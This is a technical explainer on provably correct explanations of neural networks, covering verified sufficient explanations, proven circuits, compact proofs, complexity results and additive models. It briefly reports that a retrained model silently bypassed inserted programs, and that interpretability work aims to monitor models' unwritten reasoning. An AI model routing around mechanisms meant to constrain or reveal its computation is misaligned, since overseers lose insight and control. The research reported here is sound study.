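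A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Applicant A's second unit outputs 0.4, so patching it to zero cuts the score from 0.8 to 0.4. But if each of A's features can change by at most 0.1, the unit's output stays between 0.3 and 0.5, and patching in any value from that range moves the score by at most 0.1. So with δ = 0.1, {first unit} passes the second test, even though A's credit guarantees the loan by itself. The test lets us leave out a component that hardly varies within the region, however much it contributes. In a small enough region, even an empty circuit passes. In one run that required both guarantees, the search returned an empty circuit, which the researchers excluded from their results.

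### How often tested circuits fail

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and try to remove one component at a time, working from the last layer to the first. One version of the search checks each removal by comparing outputs on three images of the same class, and the other uses the verifier. The components are single units in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the others. TaxiNet, the only network that isn't a classifier, computes a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a picture of the runway.

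In the table, "inputs" is the first guarantee and "patches" is the second. The tested circuits all used zero patching.

| Network | Components | Guarantee | Size, tested circuit | Tested circuits that failed verification | Size, proven circuit | Time, proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | inputs | 12.6 | 81% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| | | patches | 20.0 | 42% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | inputs | 28.9 | 72% | 29.6 | 991 s |
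| | | patches | 32.6 | 62% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | inputs | 16.5 | 54% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| | | patches | 65.1 | 54% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | inputs | 5.8 | 90% | 6.8 | 180 s |
| | | patches | 5.8 | 43% | 5.4 | 176 s |

The tested circuits took less than a second each to find. The failure rates leave out circuits on which the verifier ran out of time. This happened in at most 5% of cases for inputs but 31% for patches on CIFAR-10. Patching with averages instead of zeros gave similar failure rates.

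Given these rates, agreement on three images is poor evidence of agreement on nearby images. The search didn't include altered copies of the images, so the rates don't show how well a more careful test would do.

The size of the proven circuits depends heavily on the region and the tolerance. When MNIST pixels could change by 0.005, the proven circuits for the first guarantee averaged 14.5 of the 34 units. At 0.05 they averaged 28.8, so they were barely simpler than the full network. The CIFAR-10 circuits for patches contain almost the whole network, but δ was only 0.1 for patches, compared with 2.0 for inputs.

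For the three classifiers, the guarantee also covers only the output for the correct class. A proven circuit could therefore predict a different class than the network does if another class's output rose. On MNIST, the researchers also tried requiring every class's output to stay within 4.0 of the network's, and the proven circuits grew to 28.1 units. When they instead required the correct class to keep half its lead over the runner-up, 12.0 units were enough.

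### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Trying to drop each feature once is enough to make a sufficient explanation minimal. The same isn't always true of circuits, because adding a component can break a circuit that worked. Hadad and colleagues show this with a toy network that has two input bits and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The network combines all six with ⊕. Equal pairs cancel, so the output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also gives x₂ for every input. The circuit {v₁} is faithful, but {v₁, v₂} isn't. The researchers distinguish four grades of minimality, from weakest to strongest:

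| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Checks needed for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component breaks it | {v₁, v₆} | about log₂ n, by binary search |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | up to n(n + 1)/2, by repeated passes |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} | n, by a single pass, if adding components never breaks a circuit |
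| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} | exponential in the worst case |

In the first example, v₆ is superfluous. In the second, we can't remove v₂ or v₃ alone, but we can remove both together. In the third, v₂ ⊕ v₄ = x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Neither component works alone, but {v₁} is smaller. The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. But removing any one of those five changes the output, so that circuit is also locally minimal.

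Subset-minimal and cardinally minimal circuits correspond to minimal and smallest sufficient explanations. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if three conditions hold:

- The circuit has to meet both guarantees at once.
- The region for patches contains the region for inputs.
- Any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patch region also arises from a single input in that region.

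Few trained networks are likely to meet the last condition exactly, because hidden units usually share inputs. For example, two units that both compute max(0, x) always have the same output, so no input makes one of them 0 and the other 1. If a network doesn't meet the condition, a proven circuit still agrees with the network but may not be minimal.

Under the same conditions, hitting sets can be used to search for the smallest circuit, as they can for sufficient explanations. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes the network's output no longer agree with the original, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. For 50 MNIST images, the researchers looked for blocking sets of up to three units, which can take 6,579 checks per image. The blocking sets they found give a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, and some circuits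 from the single pass matched that bound.

### Other guarantees about circuits

Hadad and colleagues' proofs cover small image networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers pretrained transformers and bounds how their attention can shift when the input changes slightly. It describes a transformer that has two attention heads and continues repeated patterns perfectly. Under small changes to the input, the head with the smaller gradient is the one that shifts its attention to follow the repeated symbol. Removing that head makes the model easier to fool, though someone choosing a head to remove might pick it for its smaller gradient.

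*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a limited number of edits to the dataset won't change which circuit the search finds. The method repeats the search with randomly chosen examples deleted and leaves components unclassified when their status is too uncertain. The resulting circuit is reproducible, but it can still disagree with the network on altered inputs.

### Proofs that use an explanation

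Another approach is to prove something about the whole network and measure how much an explanation helps with the proof. Suppose all three features are uniform and independent, and we want to prove that the loan network approves at least a certain share of applicants. If we know only that the first unit's output is never negative, we can prove 20%, because credit above 0.8 is then enough for approval. If we also know this about the second unit, we can add the applicants whose income exceeds their debt by more than 0.3, which raises the proven share to 39.6%. The true share is 43.2%.

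*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to accuracy. Running a model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the model works. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof of a lower bound close to the true accuracy. The length of the proof and the tightness of the bound together therefore measure the quality of the explanation.

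They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. A proof can't assume that this description is exact, so wherever the description is silent, the proof assumes the worst possible behaviour. The researchers devised 102 proof strategies, including these:

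| Proof | Arithmetic operations, approximate | Proven accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 17 million sequences | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, with a cruder bound on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof works because of how attention averages its inputs. If the model is right on every simplified sequence containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original, it is also right on the original. Checking only these simplified sequences makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points.

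The last two proofs find the worst case of a sum differently. The cruder one minimises each term separately, even when both depend on the same number. The better one first moves most of one term into the other, which is possible because that term varies mainly with the shared number. The two proofs are about equally long, but using this fact doubles the proven accuracy.

Gross and colleagues also found that bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. The correlation was moderate, with an R² of 0.41 for the strategy that showed it most clearly.

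### Using proofs to compare explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams over how small networks learn to combine permutations, such as two successive reorderings of five objects. The researchers proposed a third explanation that accounts for both teams' findings and tested it with a verifier that doesn't assume it is correct. The verifier builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates the margin by which that network scores the right answer above the others, and bounds how much the real network's scores can differ. It counts an answer as correct only if that difference is too small to erase the margin. A false explanation can therefore lower the accuracy the verifier can guarantee, but it can't make the guarantee false.

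For five objects, the proof ran three times as fast as trying every pair of permutations and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The researchers couldn't obtain any useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. This difference is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, though a weak bound can also mean that nobody has found the right proof. For the other 55% of networks, the bound alone doesn't show whether the problem lies in the explanation or the proof.

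Gross and colleagues' transformers had no MLP, which is often the hardest part to explain. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one that helps to add two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that its 512 units approximate the integral

∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

for φ from −π to π. Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each unit supplies one rectangle under the curve, as in the usual approximation of an area. The researchers could therefore bound the error from the positions and widths of the rectangles, without running the network on every pair. The proven bounds were 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors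 were 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors from neighbouring rectangles cancel.

### Small errors that add up

Cancellation of errors was also the main obstacle for Gross and colleagues. In their transformers, a product of several matrices determines the attention, and a much simpler matrix approximates this product well. To shorten the proof further, they tried simplifying each matrix in the product separately. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the proof had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting accuracy bound was useless.

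They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. If so, a correct explanation of a deep network might never lead to a short proof, because the network's accuracy would depend partly on errors that happen to cancel. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour, which would give up the guarantee.

The same problem limits attempts to automate the proofs, which people have written by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a tool trained to describe a model's activations in many layers as combinations of a few features. The proof treats each feature separately and bounds the error from features that affect the same unit. In tests on a language model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.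 Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions between features raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still described the activations almost as well.

### Checking each step of an explanation

A compact proof establishes a network's accuracy but doesn't directly test whether each step of the explanation matches what the network does. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms for this. They treat an explanation as a program with as many steps as the network has parts. One set of functions translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. Each axiom must hold for at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

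1. **Prefix equivalence:** after each step, the program and the network have reached the same intermediate result.
2. **Component equivalence:** each step gives the right result when it starts from the network's own previous result.
3. **Prefix replaceability:** replacing the network's first few parts with the program's steps doesn't change the final answer.
4. **Component replaceability:** replacing any single part doesn't change the final answer.

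The second and fourth axioms test each step on its own, so they can miss errors that build up from one step to the next. The other two axioms catch these errors.

The main example is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause joins two terms with "or", as in "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)". The transformer was right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to Palumbo and colleagues, its first layer reads the clauses, and 34 of the 512 MLP units in its second layer then test whether particular true/false assignments satisfy the formula. The output is "satisfiable" if any of these 34 units is active.

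They tried two descriptions of the 34 units. The simple rules list the assignments that activate each unit, while the detailed rules are decision trees, which can also include assignments that make a unit less active. The error rates are upper limits with 95% confidence:

| Program replaces the network up to | Different intermediate result | Different final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
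| Testing assignments, detailed rules | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Testing assignments, simple rules | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The simple rules preserve the final answer better but describe the units less accurately. Most patching tests compare only outputs, so someone relying on them would choose the less accurate description.

These checks are statistical, unlike the proofs about circuits. They used about 80,000 random formulas, so the error rates could be much higher for unusual formulas. The axioms also don't determine how to translate between symbols and activations. Palumbo and colleagues count a unit as active if its activation is above 0.5, but set it to 2 when they translate the symbols back into activations. Without this amplification, replacing the network's parts with the detailed rules changed 24.9% of the answers instead of 1.3%.

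They also tested a published explanation of a transformer that does modular addition. For one of its steps, the error rate was 0.03% when two intermediate results counted as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, and 100% when the values were compared after rounding to one decimal place.

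## Why are these explanations hard to compute, and for how large a network can it be done?

Better verifiers and search orders have made explanations much faster to find, but better software can't remove all of the work. Complexity theory describes how quickly the remaining work must grow, in the worst case, as a problem gets larger.

### Four classes of problems

- **P:** an algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
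- **NP:** a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Can changing two features reverse this decision?" is in NP, because the changed input proves a "yes".
- **coNP:** a "no" has such a proof. "Is {credit} a sufficient explanation?" is in coNP, because one counterexample proves a "no".
- **Σ₂ᵖ:** the question has the form "is there a u such that, for every v, some easily checked condition holds?" An example is "Is there a sufficient explanation with at most five features?" Naming the five features doesn't prove a "yes", because someone still has to check them, and that is a coNP problem.

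A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists. They believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are even harder.

### The theorems about explanations

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) classified each question about a decision by its computational complexity, assuming that every feature is 0 or 1.

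| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most k features reverse the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the free features lead to approval? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

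#P is a class of counting problems, which researchers believe to be harder than Σ₂ᵖ.

ReLU networks are hard to explain because they can compute logical formulas. If x and y are 0 or 1, then max(0, 1 − x) is "not x" and max(0, x + y − 1) is "x and y", so we can turn any logical formula into a network that accepts exactly the inputs that make the formula true. If this network rejects an input, the empty set of features is a sufficient explanation only if no input makes the formula true. A fast way to check explanations would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem.

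In a linear classifier, each feature has a fixed effect on the score. We can find the smallest sufficient explanation by ranking the features by effect and keeping only as many from the top as needed.

For a ReLU network, a minimal explanation is much easier to compute than a smallest one. Computing a minimal explanation takes one verifier query per feature. No polynomial number of queries is enough to find a smallest one in the worst case, under standard assumptions, as Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* The 784 pixels of an MNIST image, for example, have 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets.

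These are worst-case results, and many real queries are much easier. The theorems also don't measure how readable a model is. Finding a smallest explanation is NP-complete even for a decision tree, which people usually consider easy to understand, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one. Having few layers doesn't make the problems in the table easy either. Only a finer analysis, which rests on further assumptions, separates shallow networks from deep ones, showing for example that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

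The search for a smallest circuit has the same form as the search for a smallest explanation, but with components instead of features. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied such searches in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) cites their work among the evidence that finding smallest explanations stays hard even for simplified networks, such as those with one hidden layer.

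### Explanations that hold with high probability

Allowing a few exceptions seems as if it should make the problem easier. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set of features δ-relevant if fixing them, and choosing the others at random, leaves the decision unchanged with probability at least δ. For applicant A, with the free features uniform between 0 and 1, the probabilities are:

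| Feature fixed | Probability that A still gets the loan |
|---|---|
| credit | 100% |
| income | 72.5% |
| debt | 64.5% |

With δ = 0.7, income alone is therefore good enough.

In theory, finding a small δ-relevant set is extremely hard. The problem is complete for NPᴾᴾ, the class of problems that would be in NP if we could instantly tell whether a probability exceeds a threshold. But the probability is only hard to judge when it is very close to the threshold. About 2,400 random inputs are enough to distinguish, with 95% confidence, a set with a probability of at least δ from one with a probability of at most δ − 0.05, however large the network is.

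Sampling makes each set easier to check, but searching over the sets is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d¹⁻ᵅ of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Returning all the features is already within a factor d, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a much better result, even if it only has to tell clearly good sets from clearly bad ones.

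Dropping features one at a time also becomes less reliable. Fixing an extra feature can't make a sufficient explanation insufficient, but it can lower the probability of the decision. The loan network rejects 56.8% of all applicants. If we fix debt at applicant B's value of 0.4, it rejects only 51.5%. With δ = 0.55, the empty set explains B's rejection but {debt} doesn't. So a loop that can't drop any single feature might still be able to drop two together. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) relaxes the definition so that a polynomial-time algorithm can find minimal sets, but only for decision trees.

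### Networks that are easier to explain

Another option is to restrict the network. A neural additive model contains a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

No feature's effect depends on another feature, so a verifier can work out separately how far each one could move the score towards the other decision. Bassan and colleagues free the features in order, starting with the one that could move the score least, for as long as the decision cannot change. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.5, and income can lower it by at most 0.1, debt by 0.3 and credit by 0.6. Freeing income and debt can lower the score by at most 0.4, so it stays positive. Freeing credit as well could make it negative, so {credit} is the smallest sufficient explanation.

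The verifier first bounds each feature's contribution to the output, which it can do for all features in parallel. A binary search then finds the cut-off, so the number of remaining checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues describe the overall number of checks as linear. Bassan and colleagues found smallest explanations this way in less time than earlier algorithms took to find only minimal ones.

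People usually interpret additive models by plotting each feature's contribution at sampled points. The plot can miss a narrow dip between those points, so a reader may wrongly conclude that one feature guarantees the decision. The verifier's bounds rule out this mistake.

But this restriction is severe enough to exclude even the loan network, because the effect of debt depends on income. Refaeli and colleagues therefore allow components that depend on several features. The loan network fits this form, with one component for income and debt, max(0, income − debt), and one for credit, max(0, credit − 0.5).

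### Interactions make the problem hard again

Refaeli and colleagues state that finding a smallest explanation is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if each component has at most a constant number of features. This is because small components can encode a formula that is true if at least one of its terms holds, where a term is a condition such as "a and b and not c". Each term gets a component that outputs 1 if the term holds and 0 otherwise. The score is the sum of these outputs minus ½, so it is positive exactly when the formula is true.

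The proof in the paper has a gap because it limits each term to d variables but also requires one term to contain every variable. The whole formula then has at most d variables, so a computer could quickly try every case. The theorem is still true, and components of at most three features are enough to prove it. The standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem asks whether we can choose values for some variables so that the formula holds whatever values the others take. For each variable whose value we choose, we give the network two features, one standing for "true" and the other for "false", and both equal to 1 in the input. A further component makes the score negative if both become 0. If an explanation may fix only as many features as there are pairs, a sufficient one has to fix exactly one feature in each pair, which amounts to choosing "true" or "false" for that variable.

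### Strong sufficiency

One way around this is to demand more of an explanation. A set is strongly sufficient if the decision holds even when each component can choose its own values for the free features. Refaeli and colleagues illustrate this with three features that are each 0 or 1, and the input (1, 0, 1). One component depends on x₁ and x₂, and the other on x₂ and x₃. With x₁ and x₃ fixed at 1, their outputs are:

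| x₂ | First component | Second component | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is positive either way, so {x₁, x₃} is sufficient. But it isn't strongly sufficient, because the first component could take x₂ = 0 while the second takes x₂ = 1, which gives a score of −4. No real input can give x₂ two values at once, so the test is stricter than necessary. Every set that passes is sufficient in the ordinary sense, but the smallest set that passes may be larger than the smallest ordinary explanation.

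This makes the components independent. For each component and each choice of free features, a verifier bounds how much the component could reduce the score. An optimiser then looks for the smallest explanation in which these reductions add up to no more than the original margin. It solves the problem once with optimistic bounds and once with pessimistic ones. If the two answers differ in size, the verifier tightens the bounds and the optimiser tries again. The number of rounds grows only linearly with the size of the model.

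Strong and ordinary sufficiency are the same when the components share no features. For applicant A, the income-and-debt component can fall by as much as 0.7, whether one or both of its features vary, and the credit component can fall by 0.4. The margin is 0.8, so we can free income and debt but not credit as well, which makes {credit} the smallest explanation. Overlapping components can be merged first, and the method remains practical as long as the merged groups are small. Refaeli and colleagues call such networks sparse.

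They tested both versions on nine datasets, using components of one or two features and letting each free feature change by up to 0.1. The table gives the average share of features kept and the average time. The figures in brackets are the better of two results from the one-at-a-time loop, which used the same verifier.

| Dataset | Strong: kept | Strong: seconds | Sparse: kept | Sparse: seconds |
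|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 25.7% (45.2%) | 63 (2,200) | 19.5% (23.7%) | 867 (1,070) |
| Bike Sharing | 33.5% (36.3%) | 61 (1,137) | 23.5% (29.1%) | 243 (582) |
| Breast Cancer | 4.0% (2.7%) | 127 (3,082) | 1.6% (1.7%) | 46 (166) |
| California Housing | 19.7% (16.0%) | 72 (18) | 15.7% (15.8%) | 50 (10) |
| COMPAS | 50.6% (39.9%) | 26 (1,806) | 19.7% (23.7%) | 40 (168) |
| Diabetes | 10.2% (9.8%) | 38 (142) | 8.8% (9.7%) | 69 (59) |
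| German Credit | 64.9% (73.9%) | 137 (3,550) | 31.3% (54.8%) | 216 (1,620) |
| Heart Disease | 29.1% (27.1%) | 131 (2,766) | 18.9% (24.5%) | 183 (921) |
| HELOC | 38.4% (72.0%) | 910 (3,596) | 21.1% (55.2%) | 710 (2,991) |

The strong version was fastest on eight of the nine datasets but gave the smallest explanations on only four. The sparse version gave the smallest explanations on all nine, as the theory guarantees, and was fastest on seven. (The paper's text mentions only California Housing as an exception, but the loop was also faster on Diabetes.) The sparse networks were at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate than those with a component for every pair.

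The computation required grows quickly as more features interact. On the Bike Sharing dataset, the sparse method solved every case with components of up to three features, but the search became much harder with four.

These methods do not explain an existing network that has a different form. For such a network, Refaeli and colleagues suggest detecting which features interact in it, training a sparse additive network with those interactions, and explaining the new network instead. The new network can be nearly as accurate, but the guarantee applies to it and not to the original.

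### Networks that explain themselves

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) trains networks to output, along with each decision, a short set of features meant to be sufficient for it. This avoids the search, but training can't guarantee that the set is sufficient. A verifier could check it with a single query, which is still a coNP-complete problem but much less work than one query per feature. Like additive networks, this approach requires control over the training.

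### How large a network each method can handle

The table compares the largest or most demanding cases for the main kinds of explanation. The times come from different computers, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Explanation | Network | Time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient, ordinary network (Ignatiev and colleagues) | one hidden layer of up to 20 units | often unfinished after 30 minutes | sufficient and smallest |
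| Smallest sufficient, sparse additive network (Refaeli and colleagues) | components of two features | 40 seconds to 14 minutes | sufficient and smallest |
| Minimal sufficient (VeriX+, *Explaining, Fast and Slow*) | traffic-sign classifiers | 4 minutes to 3 hours | sufficient and minimal |
| Sufficient, from bounds (FAME) | residual network with seven layers | 32 minutes | sufficient, perhaps not minimal |
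| Logical formula (Kolárik and colleagues) | 14 layers of 50 units | up to 15 minutes | formula implies the decision |
| Correction (Polaris) | 4,096 hidden units | 13 minutes | valid and stable, perhaps not the nearest |
| Surrogate program (Torfah and colleagues) | 1,000 hidden units | 9 seconds | best trade-off on the sample, statistical elsewhere |
| Circuit (Hadad and colleagues) | 72 convolutional filters | 50 to 90 minutes | close agreement throughout a region |
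| Circuit in a rebuilt model (Somani) | the size of GPT-2 | 67 seconds | correct on 1,280 prompts |
| Programs for attention heads (Hayes and colleagues) | 3 billion parameters | about $150 for four models | none |

Verification has handled easy queries about a network with 138 million parameters, but explanations have been computed only for much smaller networks. Computing an explanation usually takes many queries, and each one is harder because the explanation has to let as many features as possible vary.

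The methods at the bottom of the table reach larger models by proving less.

### The largest language models

Transformers add another difficulty because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so a transformer isn't linear within regions as a ReLU network is. The competition results showed that verifiers struggle even with very small transformers. Refaeli and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers don't scale to state-of-the-art networks of any kind.

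Somani comes closest to a proven explanation at the scale of a real language model, but the proof is about a circuit, not about which inputs were sufficient. The model chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation. Attempts to verify circuits found in a trained model failed, so Somani rebuilt the model for easier verification, using a piecewise-linear form of attention, removing layer normalisation, and replacing attention heads with short synthesized programs. In earlier tests on a small model, retraining after the heads were replaced had let the model silently bypass the programs, so Somani retrained only the parameters that pass on the programs' results.

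The final circuit passes through one MLP and one program. A solver proved that it chooses the right mark for all 1,280 prompts, and that changing its final internal values by up to 0.01 never alters the choice. Running the circuit on every prompt would also have established the first result, but not the second, because it covers infinitely many changes.

The proof doesn't apply to an ordinary GPT-2, and the rebuilt model predicts text slightly worse than one trained in the usual way (a loss of 3.21 instead of 3.13). The results also depend heavily on the task. For the very similar problem of choosing the right closing bracket, the only exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads.

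Researchers are much further from a complete account of a model. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but didn't succeed.

The interpretability teams at two leading companies have moved away from this goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that could help safety within 18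 months. Anthropic's team changed focus partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so it wants tools that can monitor their internal activity soon. The decision is evidence that full understanding isn't close, but it doesn't show that full understanding is impossible.

Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most individual units in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable design problems. If he is right, good candidate explanations should become easier to find. A verifier would still have to prove them, and understanding each unit separately doesn't bound what the units can do together.

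## Does a proven explanation tell people what they need to know?

A proof guarantees that an explanation is correct, but applicant A can still learn very little from the explanation. How much A learns depends first on which altered applicants the guarantee covers.

### The region decides the answer

A has an income of 0.9, debt of 0.2 and credit of 0.9, which gives a score of 0.8. Suppose each feature can change by at most r. While both hidden units stay on, the lowest possible score is 0.8 − 3r, which is positive if r is below about 0.267. The loan is then certain and the explanation is empty. Larger regions give other answers:

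| Largest change to each feature | Minimal sufficient explanations of A's approval |
|---|---|
| below 0.267 | the empty set |
| from 0.267 to just under 0.4 | {income}, {debt} or {credit} |
| 0.4 or more | {credit} or {income, debt} |

A verifier can prove every row, but A would believe different things depending on which row A read. The middle row might lead A to think that a debt of 0.2 is enough to get the loan, even though the network rejects an applicant with that debt, an income of 0.3 and credit of 0.4.

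An empty explanation is just as easy to misread. Boumazouza and colleagues call all the features irrelevant when the decision holds throughout the region, but this only means that no change within the region alters the decision. A bank could make almost any explanation empty by choosing a small enough region.

The right size for the region an explanation covers depends on the question. A tiny region suits someone who worries about noise in a camera image. For a loan, the region should probably cover the differences between real applicants. A verifier can't choose the region, so an explanation is incomplete unless it states the region it covers.

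### Inputs that never occur

Letting every feature take any value avoids having to choose r, but it includes combinations of values that no real applicant has. The explanation then has to fix extra features just to account for those combinations.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, remove such inputs by adding background knowledge to the definition. If K is a condition that every real input meets, a set S is sufficient if

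for every x′ in Ω: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, and K(x′) holds, then f(x′) = c.

In one of their examples, doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, so the reason "the patient takes drug A and not drug B" can be shortened to "the patient takes drug A".

Suppose the bank only accepts applications from people whose debt is at most half their income. A's income of 0.9 then limits debt to 0.45, so the first hidden unit outputs at least 0.45 and the score is at least 0.15. Income alone now guarantees the loan, so the explanation shrinks from {income, debt} to {income}. This result depends on the definition ignoring impossible applicants. If it counted them as rejections, income alone would no longer be enough. Gorji and Rubin show that this alternative gives the longest explanations.

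Experts can write such rules by hand. *ReasonX* (2026) accepts them as linear constraints, which can express the bank's limit on debt. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) instead extracts rules from the training data, such as "every husband is married". It keeps only rules that have no exceptions in that data, and these rules were over 99% accurate on average on new data.

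They tested the effect on several types of model, including binarized neural networks, whose weights and hidden outputs are all 1 or −1. The table gives the average number of features in the smallest explanation and the smallest flipping set for these networks:

| Dataset | Sufficient, without rules | Sufficient, with rules | Flipping set, without rules | Flipping set, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
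| Adult (income) | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| Recidivism (reoffending) | 7.01 | 4.01 | 1.42 | 1.82 |

Excluding inputs that violate the rules shortens sufficient explanations, because fewer inputs can break them, but lengthens flipping sets, because some changes are no longer possible. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts a low income for a separated man, and changing his status to "married" reverses the prediction. But his record also describes him as "not in family", and the rules allow no married man with that description, so a valid correction has to change both entries. For some inputs to the binarized networks, the smallest flipping set grew from 2 features to 13, so changing only the original 2 would have described a person who could not exist under the rules.

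The guarantee now holds only for inputs that satisfy the rules. If someone with income 0.9, debt 0.9 and credit 0.2 does apply, the loan network rejects them, although {income} was supposed to be sufficient. Yu and colleagues therefore list the rules that each explanation depends on, so that a person can check them.

Background knowledge can also produce an explanation that is short, correct and odd. Suppose three people decide on a proposal by majority vote, and the first two vote yes while the third votes no. Without background knowledge, the only minimal explanation of the result is the two yes votes. But if we know that the other two vote yes whenever the third person votes no, the third person's vote is sufficient by itself, so a vote against the proposal counts as an explanation of why it passed. This example, adapted from Yu and colleagues, shows that a sufficient explanation can identify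 something that only accompanies the reason.

### Too many correct explanations

Gorji and Rubin found something similar in a decision tree that judges whether player X has won a game of noughts and crosses. On one board, X had completed the top row. The decision had 8 minimal explanations without background knowledge, 11 with the rule that no square holds both symbols, and 46 with the rule that players take turns. One of the 46 is that the bottom right corner holds an O and the three squares around it are empty. Given the rules, this guarantees the tree's verdict, but it doesn't include any X.

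The number of explanations can grow much faster. Suppose a classifier approves anyone who passes at least ten of 20 tests, and an applicant passes all 20. Any ten of the tests form a minimal explanation, so there are 184,756 minimal explanations. A person would rather read "at least ten of the 20 tests", but a list of features can't express that.

Showing only one of several explanations requires a preference among them. In a model of recovery after head injury, Gorji and Rubin found two reasons for one patient's prediction, one with three conditions and one with four. The shorter reason named the patient's age group, while the longer one only excluded the two oldest groups, so it applied to more patients. They returned both because the theory gives no reason to prefer a shorter explanation to a more general one.

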